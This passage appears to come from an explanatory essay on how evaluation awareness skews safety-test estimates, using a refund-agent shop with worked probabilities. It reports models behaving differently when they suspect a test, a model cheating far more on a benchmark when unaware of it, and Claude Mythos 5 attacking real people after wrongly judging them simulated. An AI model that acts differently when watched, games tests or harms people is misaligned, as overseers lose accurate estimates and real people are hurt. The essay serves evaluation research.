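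The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, privately considered the possibility of a test in about 29% of transcripts. The two percentages come from different tests, so the difference between them doesn't measure a trend, but other evidence suggests that test awareness can rise quickly. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. Developers may therefore need more convincing simulated customers when they replace a model.

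To correct an estimate, the shop needs to know how often the model suspects a test, and how much and in which direction that suspicion changes its behaviour. For example, if the refund agent suspects a test in 96% of test runs and 10% of real ones, the shop can't correct its estimate from those two rates alone.

| Effect of suspicion | Malfunctions with suspicion | Malfunctions without | Rate in the test | Rate in use |
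|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | 0.2% | 5% | 0.39% | 4.52% |
| None | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.50% | 0.50% |
| Less safe | 5% | 0.2% | 4.81% | 0.68% |

In the top row, the shop would probably release an agent whose malfunction probability is more than four times the limit. In the bottom row, it would reject an agent that meets the target.

The evidence on real models is mixed. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared OpenAI's safety evaluations with similar situations in real use, where agents working on long tasks came across warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six models handled these less successfully in the evaluations than in real use, so the evaluations made them look more dangerous than they were. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the evaluation was about.

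Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the models. Telling them only that the task was an evaluation made no significant difference to their success. Telling them the evaluation's true objective raised success substantially, and telling them a false objective lowered it.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found the opposite danger in an environment that tempts models to cheat. One added sentence told the model that the environment belonged to a benchmark measuring "agent behaviour". Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the previous version's barely moved, from 57% to 53%. A test that gave itself away like this would understate Fable 5.2's cheating by a factor of about five. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single environment, and peralice calls the result very tentative. The added sentence also hints at what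 the benchmark measures, so the drop may come from knowing the objective, as in Hsu and Arnesen's experiment, instead of from merely knowing about the test.

Anthropic measures evaluation awareness with tools that read a model's internal activations. In 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, a judge model linked the model's suspicion that it was being tested to a specific choice it made, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company hardly estimates the direction or size of the resulting change in behaviour. The objection is right for malfunction estimates, which require a measure of what cheema calls *evaluation invariance*, the extent to which a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. Tests of a model with 96% awareness and full invariance would still give a good estimate.

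In principle, the shop could add "suspects a test" to the chain's state and estimate the malfunction probability separately for runs without suspicion. If only 4% of test runs are free of suspicion, 1,000 runs include about 40 of them. If none of those 40 malfunctions, the upper bound is 7.2%, and collecting 299 suspicion-free runs would take about 7,500 runs in total. Even then the result could mislead, because a model may suspect a test without writing it down, and the requests that arouse no suspicion may be the easy ones.

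Models also make the reverse mistake of taking real situations for tests. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation at AISI, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A forbidden refund in the shop therefore counts as a malfunction even if the agent wrote that the customer was probably fake.

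Measuring real use is the most direct way to check whether the test result carries over. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that control should depend less on pre-release tests and more on staged release and live monitoring. The shop could give the agent real requests but hold every payment until an employee approves it. As long as nothing the agent reads reveals the hold, it will be as likely to treat a request as a test as it is in normal use. If it proposes no forbidden refund in 299 independent real requests, the shop has a 1% bound for live conditions during that period.

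The shop can also compare this trial with its simulations. A difference as large as that between 0.39% and 4.52% would show up clearly in 1,000 runs of each kind, as about 4 malfunctions against 45. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.5% to 1%, the shop would need about 4,700 runs of each kind. A small trial can therefore show that a model behaves very differently under test, but finding no difference doesn't mean the simulated estimate is accurate to within half a percentage point.
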